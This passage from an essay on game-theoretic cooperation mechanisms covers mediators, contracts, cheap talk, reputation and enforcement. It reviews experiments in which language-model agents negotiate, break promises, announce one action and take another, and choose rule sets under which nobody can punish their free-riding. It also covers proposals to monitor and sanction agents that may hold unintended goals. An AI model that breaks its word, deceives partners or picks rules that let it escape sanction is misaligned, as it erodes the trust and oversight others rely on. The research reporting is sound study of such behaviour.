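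Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers*, attach a different condition to the payments. A player receives the money only if it sticks to its assigned strategy, as if the money sat in escrow until after play. A player then gains nothing by only abandoning its strategy or only withdrawing a payment, but it may still gain by doing both. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues add a mediator that offers the payments and strategies as one binding package, which each player can only accept or decline. The outcome with the highest total payoff can then be an equilibrium in any finite game, without outside money.

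Each repair thus relies on a rule the players did not negotiate, whether a limit on promises, a requirement of consent or a package deal. If they had to negotiate that rule too, they would face the same kind of problem one level up. The regress stops when somebody imposes a procedure or the players already share one.

An agent that relies on a mediator has to judge whether the mediator is honest, instead of judging its partner. Delegating weakly dominates defecting in our game only if the mediator does what it announced. Suppose Column has delegated, but Row suspects that the mediator secretly works for Column and will cooperate for Row while defecting for Column. If the mediator is honest with probability *h*, Row gets 2*h* on average by delegating and 1 by defecting. Row should therefore delegate only if it thinks the mediator is more likely to be honest than not.

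### When language models write the contracts

Tewolde and colleagues include both mediation and contracts in their tests of language models, but the most detailed evidence on how models draft and use agreements comes from *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. In its game, two players cross a four-by-four board of colored tiles, and each step uses up a chip of the tile's color. One player has nearly all red chips and the other nearly all blue. A player that reaches the far corner scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player that doesn't scores 0. Players can promise to cover some of each other's steps with their own chips, but they can also break the promise. On some boards neither player can finish without the other's chips, on others only one player needs help, and on the rest neither does.

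Six models released in 2025 played against copies of themselves on 80 boards and were told to care only about their own score. Before moving, they could negotiate a contract for up to eight turns. In one version, a separate judge model turned the agreement about tiles into code, both players confirmed it, and software then transferred the chips. In another, the agreement stayed in ordinary English, and the judge reread the negotiation at every move to decide whether the agreement covered that move. In a third, players agreed to share points for finishing.

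Without contracts, the players achieved 77% of the highest possible joint score on average. Contracts about tiles, written in code, raised this to 89%. Contracts about points made little difference (78%), and with contracts in English the players scored slightly lower than with none (75%).

Coded contracts, in which software hands over the chips, also made the models' scores more alike and made an untrustworthy partner matter much less. Without the contracts, joint scores ranged from 52% for Qwen-3-30B, which broke 94% of its promises, to 97% for Llama Maverick. With them, the range was 82% to 96%. The effect was larger when different models met on boards where each needed the other. When GPT-4.1 moved first against Qwen-3-30B without a contract, GPT-4.1 averaged 0 out of a possible 70 and Qwen averaged 8. With a coded contract, they averaged 54 and 47.

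Most of the benefit of coded contracts seems to come from solving the problem of trust. In a second version of the game, players could swap chips on the spot, so nobody had to rely on a promise, and contracts raised the average only from 81% to 84%.

Ambiguity does not seem to explain the poor results of contracts in English. The judge made only 3 mistakes in the 1,155 moves it approved, and the English contracts covered about as many tiles as the coded ones, roughly 2.6 per game. On boards where each model needed two chips from the other, the models still had to trade beyond the contract. They accepted half as many further deals under English contracts as under coded ones (0.7 per game against 1.4). When they refused to trade, they cited the contract 94% of the time under English contracts and 74% under coded ones. They failed to notice that their binding agreements didn't get them to the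 goal. Both models finished on 46% of these boards with an English contract, 61% with no contract and 79% with a coded one.

Drafting a contract also took skill, even though the prompt listed a best route for each player. In one published negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, neither could finish alone. The opening offer mistakenly included a red chip for a blue tile, and the other copy wrongly replied that it didn't need help. They agreed on a usable contract only after several corrections. Reliability is also a different trait from willingness to sign a contract. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 99% of its promises without a contract but agreed to contracts only 67% of the time, against an average of 86%.

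Bargaining skill mattered most on boards where only one player needed help. The stronger player could have asked for compensation for its chips, but in 49% of the coded contracts on these boards, each side covered the same number of tiles. The weaker player's average score rose by 68%, while the stronger player's did not change significantly. Both players scored more than they could have alone on only 6% of these boards. Most models played each board once, so the figures for single models are rough, but the average gap between the two sides is large. The software would have enforced a deal that compensated the stronger player just as reliably, but the models seldom negotiated one.

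## Is communication a skill or a channel?

The software in the board-game experiment gave the models turns to negotiate, but they still had to find something useful to say. A channel determines who can send what to whom, what they must give up to send it, and what proof they can offer. Skill in using the channel determines whether agents attach the same meanings to words, say what helps, and judge correctly whom to believe.

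### What free talk can change

Cheap talk leaves defection dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a promise to cooperate carries no information. Row gains 2 if Column cooperates instead of defecting, whether Row itself cooperates or defects. Row therefore has as much reason to promise cooperation when it plans to defect as when it plans to cooperate, so Column should ignore the promise, however eloquent it is.

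Talk can do more in Hillas and Kohlberg's game. Two players, Row and Column, each get 9 if both take a risk and 8 if both play safe. If only one takes the risk, that player gets 0 and the other gets 7. Row should take the risk only if it thinks Column is more than 80% likely to do the same. Suppose Column announces that it will take the risk. If Column were planning to play safe, it would want Row to play safe too, since Column would then get 8 instead of 7. Column therefore has no reason to lie, so Row can believe the announcement and take the risk, and both get 9.

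This argument fails if the payoffs change slightly, even with the same channel and agents. Suppose that playing safe yields a payoff of 7 if both do it and 8 if the partner takes the risk. Column now wants Row to take the risk whatever Column plans to do, so its announcement is no longer evidence of its plans.

Even where talk can help, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody listens and so nobody says anything meaningful. For talk to work, the agents have to share a habit of taking words at face value, which language models seem to have. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a pilot test with a four-player Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperating gives the best result if everyone does it but is risky otherwise. Groups of four different models never cooperated without messages, but cooperated 96.7% of the time when each model could send one word. Groups of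 two pairs of related models cooperated 52.2% of the time without messages and 100% with them, so similar agents depended less on messages.

### A signal that neither agent controls

Agents sometimes need a shared signal instead of a promise. Suppose Row and Column both want the same delivery slot, and each can yield or insist:

| | Column yields | Column insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
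| **Row insists** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The platform picks one of three outcomes at random, with equal probability: both yield, only Row insists, or only Column insists. It then tells each agent only its own part. If Row is told to insist, it knows that Column has been told to yield, so Row gets 7 by insisting and 6 by yielding. If Row is told to yield, Column is equally likely to yield or insist, so Row averages 4 by yielding and 3.5 by insisting. Row does best to follow its instruction in both cases, and so does Column, which makes this a correlated equilibrium. Each agent averages 5.

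Without the signal, the best equilibrium that treats the agents alike has each yield with probability two thirds, for an expected payoff of about 4.67 each. A public coin toss for the slot gives each an expected payoff of 4.5. The private instructions give a higher payoff because they sometimes get both agents to yield. If Row could also see Column's instruction, it would insist whenever Column was going to yield, so the two would never both yield.

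An analyst can model the signal as part of the game by adding an opening chance move, after which each agent learns its instruction. A strategy now specifies what to do after each instruction, and "do as instructed" is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the modified game that takes little skill to play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same device does not produce cooperation, because an agent instructed to cooperate would still gain by defecting.

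### Replacing the mediator with a conversation

The platform in this example is a mediator that only recommends, unlike the mediators that act for the agents. Players can often reproduce it by talking among themselves, even though it looks like infrastructure. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) proves that they can do so if the number of players is more than three times the number who might deviate together. Four players are enough if only one might deviate, as in the result that Hillas and Kohlberg cite, and seven are enough if two might deviate together. In some games with fewer players, a mediator can support an equilibrium that conversation cannot.

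These numbers apply when messages arrive in fixed rounds. If messages can take arbitrarily long, there must be more than four times as many players as possible conspirators, which means at least five players for one conspirator and nine for two. One reason is that nobody can tell a player who refuses to send a message from one whose message is late. A group of four could therefore replace the mediator on one platform and fail on another with less reliable delivery, however good its members are at following the protocol.

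Such results rely on a technique from cryptography and distributed computing that lets a group compute something from its members' private inputs without revealing anything beyond the result. Here the players jointly make the random draw, and each learns only its own instruction.

Row and Column are too few for this, but encryption can make up for the missing players. In 2000, the cryptographers Yevgeniy Dodis, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin published a protocol for two. Applied to the delivery slot, it runs roughly as follows:

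1. Row lists the three outcomes in a random order, encrypts each agent's part separately and sends the list to Column.
2. Column picks a line without being able to read it. It disguises the line so that Row can't recognise it, adds a secret number to its own part and sends both parts back.
3. Row decrypts them. It can read its own instruction, but Column's is still masked by the secret number. Row returns the masked part.
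4. Column subtracts the secret number and reads its instruction.

At each step, the agents also prove that they have followed the protocol, and the proofs reveal nothing else. Row might still quit after reading its own instruction, but Column would then insist on the slot, leaving Row with at most 2. Row can expect 4 or 7 if it carries on. The protocol assumes that neither agent has the computing power to break the encryption.

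So the agents can do part of what the platform did, provided they have the skill to run the protocol and a channel to run it over. The other kind of mediator is harder to replace, because talking does not let Row hand over its choice. The two agents therefore cannot create by talking the "delegate" action that solves the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Statements that come with proof

Some channels can carry proof as well as claims. If the platform can certify how much stock a firm holds, an agent doesn't have to rely on its partner's claim. Agents usually disclose the facts once they can prove them, because others assume the worst of anyone who stays silent.

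This can fail when the proof reveals too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war. The first offers the second a share of disputed territory without knowing whether the second's army is strong or weak. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover the army's weak point, which the first country could then attack. The second country may therefore refuse inspection even if its army is strong. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers less than a strong country would accept, and they fight a war that harms both.

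Di Giovanni and Clifton's remedy is to make disclosure conditional. Each player submits a commitment device that reveals its private information only to players whose devices commit them to the agreed plan. Here, the plan would include dividing fairly and not attacking the weak point. If a player submits a different device, the others reveal nothing to that player and punish it. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any outcome the players could reach by pooling their information, as long as each player expects at least as much as it could get if the others punished it and withheld their private information.

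They introduce conditional disclosure as an ability of transparent computer agents, but they model it mathematically as a "higher-level" game in which players choose devices. The rules of that game make false disclosure impossible. A real agent would need a partner who can check its disclosures, much as Gauthier's agent needs a partner who can recognise its disposition.

An agent may also need to prove that it no longer knows something. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer of information wants to inspect it before paying, but has no reason to pay after seeing it. Suppose Row has found a cheaper supplier and offers to sell Column the name. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) proposes letting Column's agent read the name inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip designed to be unreadable even to the machine's owner. The chip can prove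 to Row which program is running there. If that program deletes the name unless Column pays, Row can safely let the agent read it.

An AI agent with the right hardware can prove that it has forgotten something, whereas a person can only promise to forget. Schlegel and Sun therefore model access to this technology as turning the game into a new one. The hardware is imperfect, and researchers have extracted secrets from such chips by, for example, observing the timing of memory operations. Column's agent must also be able to judge the information's value while it still remembers it.

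### Why talk works on people

Cooperation in one-shot dilemmas rises "dramatically" when subjects can talk first, according to *Covenants without Swords* (Bicchieri 2002), even though non-binding talk should make no difference in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet 2010) combined 45 estimates from one-shot and repeated dilemmas and found a large average effect of about one standard deviation. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. Subjects were presumably equally good at communicating in both cases, so the difference seems to come from the channel.

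The richer channel seems to help mainly by letting people judge their partners. In a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment by He, Offerman and van de Ven, communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. They attribute about 74% of the increase to subjects becoming better at recognising cooperative partners and adjusting their own choice, and the other 26% to subjects not wanting to break promises. They found no sign that talk worked by making people feel closer to each other.

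Neither mechanism contradicts the theory, because someone who dislikes breaking promises or exploiting a cooperator has different payoffs from those in the table, as Beckmann would point out. By talking, such people can find each other, as Gauthier's constrained maximisers need to, and make promises that bind them because they care about keeping their word.

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports an experiment in which people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with GPT-5.2. A single chat before each game raised the human players' cooperation from 49% to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. Repetition makes mutual cooperation a possible equilibrium, so talking could help players settle on it. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that one chat was enough because the AI was predictable. It opened with cooperation in at least nine games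 out of ten and rarely defected first. The human players kept nearly all their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish.

More communication does not always help, even among people. *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* describes another repeated game in which some forms of communication did not raise cooperation, and letting strangers publicly commit to their actions lowered it.

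### The same channel with different models

Language models seem less likely to keep their word. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models play one-shot games after announcing an action on each model's behalf. The models took a different action in 56.6% of scenarios. They might treat promises they made themselves differently.

Giving models a message channel can still change their behavior a good deal. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had 19,200 pairs of small open models play ten rounds of one of four games. In half the pairs, each agent sent its partner a single non-binding sentence before every round. Messages raised the rate of mutual cooperation by 26 to 30 percentage points in all four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma.

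The gain was surprisingly similar across games, given that in one of them cooperating is the dominant action and there is no conflict for talk to resolve. This is partly because some models played erratically without messages. Among copies of Qwen, 91.5% switched action after every round. Across all models, messages cut the rate of switching from 63.8% to 18.9%.

Lorè and colleagues also replayed recorded games with the partner's latest message replaced by other text, and calculated how often the models would be expected to switch. For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 points and irrelevant text reduced it by 7.4. For Falcon, irrelevant text reduced it about as much as the real message did. Some of the apparent benefit of communication may therefore have come from the extra text in the prompt, which helped agents play consistently when they could not do so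 without it.

In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had mostly older models play one-shot games after telling them to be cooperative or selfish. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish copies of GPT-4o cooperated more when they could talk in English. Selfish copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 2% of the time after talking in English, but 53% after exchanging numbers with no agreed meaning. Cooperative copies of Mistral Large became less cooperative when the researchers showed them random numbers. The effect of opening a channel depended on the model, and even its direction was hard to predict.

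Who hears a message may matter too. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five copies of a model decided how much to pay into a common pool. On average, the models contributed something 59% of the time without messages, 92% with public messages and 70% with only private ones. But each set-up had only five runs, and Gemini's rate without messages was 96% in one batch and 55.5% in another, so the gap between public and private messages may not be reliable.

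The clearest evidence that agents need shared meanings comes from a game in which five diners split a bill. Each orders a cheap or an expensive meal, and an individual always scores more by ordering the expensive one. Everyone scores 3 if all order cheap meals and 2 if all order expensive ones. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models announce their orders before choosing. Five copies of Llama-4-Maverick averaged 2.99 even though they broke their announcements 98% of the time, announcing expensive meals and then ordering cheap ones.

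A single Llama among four copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 0.82, while the others averaged 2.37. Among four copies of Claude Opus 4.6, it averaged 0.02 and the others 2.62. Llama tended to order a cheap meal when the others announced that they would, as if their announcements were binding, but the others ordered expensive meals anyway. Llama did even worse when it heard every announcement before making its own. Its way of using messages did no harm among its own copies but hurt it badly when it played with other models, so its skill at communicating can't be measured without specifying its partners.

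When Shi and colleagues mixed GPT and Claude, both models began by announcing cheap meals and ordering expensive ones. By the fourth round, they were announcing their expensive orders truthfully, and their ratings of each other's trustworthiness had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. But their payoffs were still 2 each, the same as when they lied.

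## Who does the enforcing, the players or the rules?

The diners gained nothing by announcing their orders truthfully, because an expensive meal still earned a diner a higher score than a cheap one. To change that, someone has to penalize ordering the expensive meal. The restaurant could add a surcharge, or the other diners could refuse to eat with the offender again. A surcharge is enforcement from outside, like a court's judgment, a deposit required by a platform, or software that deducts a penalty automatically. A boycott is enforcement by the players, who can also warn others or spend their own money to punish an offender.

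Outside enforcement seems to be part of the game, since it applies to whoever is playing. Enforcement by the players seems to belong partly to the agents, because it stops if they are unwilling to do it, but it also depends on the rules, including whether the players will meet again.

### The next round as a threat

Suppose Row and Column play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability *d* that they will play another. Each cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, a strategy called grim trigger. If Row keeps cooperating, it gets 2 in every round. If it defects, it gets 3 now and 1 in each later round, so it gains 1 now and loses 1 in each round after that. The expected number of later rounds is *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …, which equals *d*/(1 − *d*). Row gains nothing on average by defecting if this number is at least 1, which is true when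 *d* is at least one half.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium however high *d* is. And if both agents know which round is the last, the threat fails in theory. Neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so defecting in the round before carries no penalty, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The setting determines *d*. A platform can raise it by pairing the same firms again and lower it by shuffling them. The agents control whether they remember, retaliate and forgive, which affects how high *d* has to be. Suppose both agents return to cooperation after two rounds of mutual defection. A defector then loses only *d* + *d*², which reaches 1 when *d* is about 0.62. If they wait three rounds, about 0.54 is enough. At *d* = 0.6, only the less forgiving pair can sustain cooperation. But forgiveness limits the harm from mistakes, since under grim trigger both agents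 lose 1 in every round after a single mistake.

People respond to the setting roughly as this calculation suggests. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell to low levels as subjects gained experience. Their later survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), confirms that cooperation is more likely when it can be an equilibrium, though that alone does not guarantee cooperation.

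Some language models seem to respond to the description of the game without calculating what it implies for their choices. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had small open Qwen 2.5 models decide repeatedly how much to pay into a shared pool. They cooperated more when the prompt described the game as indefinite than when it gave a fixed end. But they did not start defecting in the last round, even when the prompt identified it as the last.

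### Strangers with records

Firms that trade only once cannot threaten to retaliate in a later trade, but they may still worry about what future partners will hear. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) gives the example of eBay, where a buyer who feels cheated can leave a bad rating and the seller may lose many other buyers.

Whether agents punish cheats can depend on what their records show. If a record shows only how often an agent has cooperated and defected, Row worsens its own record by refusing to cooperate with a known cheat, and its next partner may punish it too. Row might therefore prefer not to punish cheats, and once enough agents do the same, cheating becomes safe. A better record would mark an agent only if it defected against an unmarked partner. Wolitzky notes that the scope for cooperation often depends on whether players can see this kind of "social standing"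 or only past actions.

With such marks, a cheat gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, provided that everyone defects against marked agents. Here *d* is the chance that Row will play again with anyone, and its threshold is still one half, even if no two agents ever meet twice. Punishing a marked agent doesn't lower the punisher's payoff, because the marked agent will defect anyway and defecting is the best reply.

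Someone still has to report the cheating, and a victim who will never meet the cheat again gains nothing by doing so. On eBay, reporting could even hurt the victim. Wolitzky cites evidence from 2006 and 2007 that sellers retaliated against buyers who had rated them badly. In 2008 eBay changed its rules to keep only buyers' ratings of sellers, so that buyers could do the enforcing without getting bad ratings in return.

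Records also fail if a cheat can come back under a new name. One remedy is to put newcomers at an initial disadvantage, for example by having them cooperate in their first round while their established partners defect. In our game, every newcomer, honest or not, then gets 0 instead of 2 in that round. A cheat that gains 1 today and has to start again tomorrow therefore loses overall if *d* exceeds one half.

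### Paying to punish

Some punishments do leave the punisher worse off. Suppose that after a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent can give up 1 point to take 3 from the other. If Column is sure to punish a defection, Row gets 0 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, so it cooperates. But once Row has defected, Column would lose another point by punishing and gain nothing, so a self-interested Column won't do it, and Row can work this out. The rules let Column punish, but the threat is credible only if Column is disposed to punish at a loss. In larger groups, each player would also rather leave the punishing to someone else, which economists call the second-order free-rider problem.

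Many people will pay to punish other players. Classic experiments by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, among others, use a public goods game, a social dilemma in which players pay into a fund that grows and is then shared equally, regardless of who paid. Early studies found that the option to punish deterred free-riding.

Punishment can raise contributions without leaving the group better off. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, ran 360 versions of the game with 7,100 people. In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. It also lowered groups' earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything. At the extremes of the second wave, punishment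 raised earnings from 0.63 to 0.81 in one version and lowered them from 0.72 to 0.40 in another. Recruitment and procedure were the same throughout, so Alsobay and colleagues attribute the variation to the game's parameters. The best predictor of punishment's effect was whether players could communicate.

### Do language models punish free-riders?

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let language models choose whether to face possible punishment. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy joined one of two groups, only one of which allowed sanctions. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's fund, which multiplied them by 1.6 and shared them equally among the group's members. When all seven copies were in one group, each token a copy put in returned only about 0.23 tokens to it.

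In the group with sanctions, members could then spend up to 20 further tokens. Each token bought either a reward that gave another member 1 or a punishment that took 3 away. The copies could see what everyone had done but could not talk, and the researchers reshuffled the copies' labels every round so that none could build a reputation. The prompt did not give the copies a goal.

The researchers tested nine model variants, all now old. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table gives some of the results alongside figures from an earlier, similar experiment with humans.

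| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | near 0% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
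| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

The four models without extended reasoning each contributed more on average than any reasoning model. In one published explanation, o1-mini's reason for contributing nothing was that its group had no means of enforcing cooperation. If agents can choose their own rules, a self-interested agent can choose rules under which nobody can punish it.

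It is less clear that sanctions caused the cooperation. Copies of o3-mini at medium effort always chose the group with sanctions, yet they contributed little more than half their tokens. Llama contributed nearly everything and rarely punished anyone. The threat of punishment may have been enough to make Llama contribute, and one of its explanations does mention how its contribution might affect others' rewards and punishments. But its written reasons were mostly about the good of the group, which suggests a disposition that the sanctions did not create. Most figures are averages over five runs, but o1-preview had only one.

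*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning reduced cooperation and the punishment of free-riders. Including the reasoning model o1 in groups with GPT-4o lowered cooperation.

Models may follow a rule that requires punishment without being inclined to write one. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) let groups of six copies of GPT-OSS-120B propose and vote on their own rules. In 30 runs across three games, no group proposed a rule that members pay to punish each other. They preferred minimum contributions and appeals to fairness. An automated search outside the groups found such a rule for the public goods game, and groups that received it scored 0.472 on a measure of stability, against 0.376 for groups that wrote their own. Only ten of the 30 runs used the public goods game. The imported rules also required agents to contribute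 everything, and the agents kept doing so when Niranjani and colleagues changed the game so that contributions destroyed value.

### Names and records for AI agents

Ratings and boycotts work only if partners can recognize an agent they have dealt with or heard about before. This is harder with AI agents than with people, because a developer can run thousands of copies of an agent, rename one with a bad reputation, or put a different model behind a trusted account.

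Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose technical systems outside the agents to deal with such problems. They compare these systems to traffic lights, and agent training to driver training. One proposal, identity binding, ties an agent to a person or company that is accountable for it, as a licence plate does for a car. This gives a victim someone to hold responsible, and makes it harder for one person to undermine a network by using many false identities (a Sybil attack). Another proposal, an agent ID, would identify a particular running copy of an agent and could link it to any agents it creates. Certificates could add claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much human oversight it has.

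The Cooperative AI Foundation describes how IDs could combine the two kinds of enforcement. A government might issue the IDs, while agents refuse to deal with anyone who lacks one or has a bad history. The IDs would be part of the rules, but they would deter nobody if agents ignored them.

A certificate can also mislead. Chan and colleagues cite a study that found websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Much of the necessary infrastructure also doesn't exist yet. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents, and no technical standard covers every stage of delegating a task to one.

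### Rules that watch the agents

Other researchers want institutions to do the enforcing. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) doubt that training alone can keep capable agents in line, since an agent may have learned goals its developers did not intend. They propose a "governance graph", a formal description of who may act, what the institution can observe, which actions carry penalties and how it reviews evidence. Monitoring and sanctioning agents while they run should then make compliance their best choice, whatever their goals.

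*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares enforcement by the rules with enforcement by the players. Eighteen copies of DeepSeek-V3 traded goods for 200 rounds, and from round 51 on the researchers added three batches of programs that always cheated. In one market, software watched for signs such as cheating in more than 40% of recent trades and responded with a warning, then rising fines, and finally a suspension. Honest agents in that market earned an average of 1,288 points each, compared with 1,209 in a market with only communication. When the players did the enforcing, honest agents averaged 1,352 if they could cut ties with cheats and find new partners, but only 685 if they could pay 1 point to take 3 from another agent.

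Ng and Shen blame the last result on agents leaving the punishing to others. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents that never punished should have done about as well as agents that couldn't punish. Agents with the option to punish were far behind in the first 50 rounds, before any cheating programs arrived (189 points against 318), so having the option seems to have done harm. Each market ran only once, and the small gap between 1,288 and 1,209 may be chance.

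Outside enforcement also works only on behavior the enforcer can observe. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two firms whose agents develop software together. A contract can stop either agent from abandoning the project, but if nobody can measure effort, it can't stop an agent from making less effort than it could.

### Who is outside the game?

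A court is outside the game only because the analyst has not counted the judge as a player. Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016) point out in *Laws and Authority* that passing a law does not by itself change anyone's available actions or payoffs. A thief goes to prison because police, judges and jailers put him there, and each of them acts partly because of how the others would react. Connecticut had a law against contraceptives for many years, but shops sold them openly because no official intervened. Basu (2022) concludes that "the law cannot change the game" once the analyst counts everyone as a player.

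On this view, outside enforcement is enforcement by other players. Software is a partial exception because a program needs no motive to deduct a fine, though people choose to run the program and can switch it off. It is reasonable to treat enforcement as a fixed rule unless the two manufacturers' agents can influence the people who run their platform.

Norms that only the players enforce are the hardest case. Suppose Row trades in a large market that marks agents who cheat. A share *f* of the other agents defect against marked partners, and the rest cooperate with everyone. Row gets 2 per round if it stays honest. Once marked, it can keep cheating and get an average of 3 − 2*f* per round. By cheating, Row therefore gains 1 now and loses 2*f* − 1 in each later round. If everyone punishes, Row does at least as well by staying honest when *d* is at least one half, as before. If three quarters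 punish, *d* has to be at least two thirds. If half or fewer punish, Row does better by cheating, however long it expects to stay.

Row can hardly change *f* or *d*, so for Row both are equally facts about the environment. Yet *f* is a count of how many of the other agents have a certain disposition. The norm would survive if Row were replaced, but not if all the agents were replaced with ones that never punish, even if the rules of the market stayed the same.

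A norm can also look like a personal trait. Wolitzky describes an experiment in Kampala, Uganda, in which people divided money with strangers. They were substantially more generous to members of their own ethnic group than to others when the recipient could see who they were, but no more generous when the recipient could not. They seem to have favored their group because they feared sanctions within it, but an observer who never saw the anonymous condition might have thought they cared more about its members.

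A single software update may be enough to replace every AI agent at once, which is only a thought experiment with people. If every agent in Row's market runs on the same model and the developer makes that model more forgiving, *f* can fall from 1 to 0 overnight. Each agent's disposition and environment would then change at the same time.

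## What do experiments show when the rules change and the agents stay the same, and the reverse?

When a software update changes every agent in a market at once, an observer can't separate the agents' effect from the effect of the norm they sustain. Experimenters can avoid this problem by testing several kinds of agent under each of several sets of rules, then checking whether results vary more with the rules or with the agents.

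Sometimes the results do not divide neatly. Suppose two kinds of agent each play the Prisoner's Dilemma against their own copy, with and without the mediator that cooperates only if both delegate. One kind never picks an action that another option weakly dominates. The other always defects. Each agent's payoff is:

| | Without the mediator | With the mediator |
|---|---|---|
| **Avoids dominated actions** | 1 | 2 |
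| **Always defects** | 1 | 1 |

Adding the mediator raises the first kind of agent's score by 1 point and leaves the second kind's unchanged. Replacing the second kind with the first raises the score by 1 point only if there is a mediator. The extra point requires both changes, so it makes no sense to ask what share of it came from the mediator. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of changing the rules depends on who is playing.

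Before language models existed, researchers could rarely run such experiments on many mechanisms. Tewolde and colleagues point out that researchers had to build a separate program for each mechanism, so it was unclear what would count as "the same agent" under different rules. The same language model can read a description of almost any rules and play by them.

### Traders that bid at random

The best-known early evidence for the power of rules comes from *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, in which Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders in a market with programs that made random offers. They measured efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieved. For example, if a buyer values an item at 100 and the seller's cost is 60, a sale creates a gain of 40, whatever the price.

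*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes an experiment by Gode and Sunder in which twelve traders took part in a double auction. In this kind of auction, buyers can bid and sellers can ask at any time, and a trade happens as soon as a bid meets an ask. The traders were either business students or programs that drew their prices at random from 1 to 200. One version of the program could trade at a loss, while the other could name only prices at which it would not lose money. Markets of students and markets of the programs that could not make a loss both reached an efficiency of about 99%, and markets of the unrestricted programs still reached about 90%. Gode and Sunder concluded that the auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure, whatever the traders' motivation or intelligence.

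This conclusion depends on counting the ban on losses, which Gode and Sunder called a budget constraint, as a market rule. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no market could enforce it. An auctioneer can stop buyers from spending money they don't have, but buyers can bring more money than an item is worth to them, and the auctioneer doesn't know that value and so can't stop them from overpaying. Gjerstad and Shachat therefore argue that refusing to trade at a loss is a trait of the trader, and a basic form of rationality. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* likewise finds that the programs are more rational than economists had believed.

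If Gjerstad and Shachat are right, the nine-point difference between the two kinds of program measures the value of a small amount of good sense. But the programs without it still captured about nine tenths of the possible gains, and the reclassification doesn't account for that. Gjerstad and Shachat also mention earlier experiments with people that suggest that structure matters. Buyers and sellers who met at random and haggled in the 1940s achieved only a fraction of the possible gains, while those in a 1962 double auction with public bids achieved nearly all of them.

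Gjerstad and Shachat find, however, that the random programs' prices vary about five times as much as human traders' prices, with a typical standard deviation of 8.53 against 1.70. A program that learns from past bids and asks comes close to the human figure, at 1.74. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, accordingly distinguishes market outcomes that are robust to traders' intelligence from those that are sensitive to it.

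The auction also leaves traders no opportunity to cheat. A trade goes through once a bid meets an ask, so nobody can take the money and keep the goods. In a social dilemma, the rules have to overcome a temptation that these traders didn't face.

### The same models under six sets of rules

CoopEval, the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, is the first to compare several cooperation mechanisms on the same language models. It tests Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash, which is run with and without reasoning and counted as two models. All are from 2024 or 2025. The researchers instructed each model to maximise its own points.

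The models faced four dilemmas, one of which was our Prisoner's Dilemma:

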